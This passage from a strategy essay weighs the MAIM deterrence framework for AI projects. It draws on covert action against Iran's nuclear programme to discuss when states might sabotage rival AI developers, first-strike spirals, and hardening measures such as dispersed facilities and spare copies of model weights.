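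Even then, the agency might prefer to wait, because sabotage could reveal its access and cut off its best source on the rival's progress. It would want to keep watching until the project seemed truly dangerous, but not so long that it lost its chance to act. An agency with many ways in could risk losing one by acting early, while an agency with a single source would be under pressure to act as soon as it feared discovery, whether or not the project had reached a dangerous stage.

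The Iranian case suggests that covert action against AI projects is more likely than open attack, but that it has limits. Secret operations against Iran's nuclear programme did not require Hezbollah's defeat, and they did not stop Iran from reaching 60% enrichment. If hacking only slowed an AI project, the state threatening it would eventually have to choose between accepting the project and moving to attacks that risked war with a nuclear power.

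### If the target expected threats to wait

A target that expected an attack only when it was weak would not much fear the threat while it was strong. That would undermine MAIM, which needs developers to feel vulnerable throughout a project. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% while Hezbollah's arsenal was intact, even though Israel had been threatening an attack for years. Other motives can explain that decision, but it is what one would expect from a government that felt protected.

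The target would also have a reason to hurry. If it could finish before its protection weakened, the threat would never matter. Hurrying was a poor option for Iran, because an attempt to build a bomb might itself have triggered an attack, and Iran would have needed months to complete even a crude device. An AI developer, however, might hope that its rivals would not notice a recursion until it was too late.

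The threatener could anticipate this and act sooner. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which each side feels pressure to attack first because it fears the other will. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* makes a stronger claim, that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own plan. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because any game with a finite number of players and choices has such an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. But each side might sometimes attack in that equilibrium, in which case MAIM would still not be stable.

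A more cautious target would try to close its windows of vulnerability. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and also recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. A state that could survive sabotage would have less reason to fear it, and its rival would gain less by attempting it.

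MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival which hardened its project, and refused both transparency and negotiation despite repeated warnings, would confirm its hostile intentions. But the rival might just be afraid of an attack, especially if it had seen Iran attacked after its air defences and Hezbollah were weakened. The safest protections would be those a state can put in place quickly and without attracting attention, such as spare copies of model weights and better computer security. An underground data centre could take years to finish, and other states would have a reason to attack before it opened.
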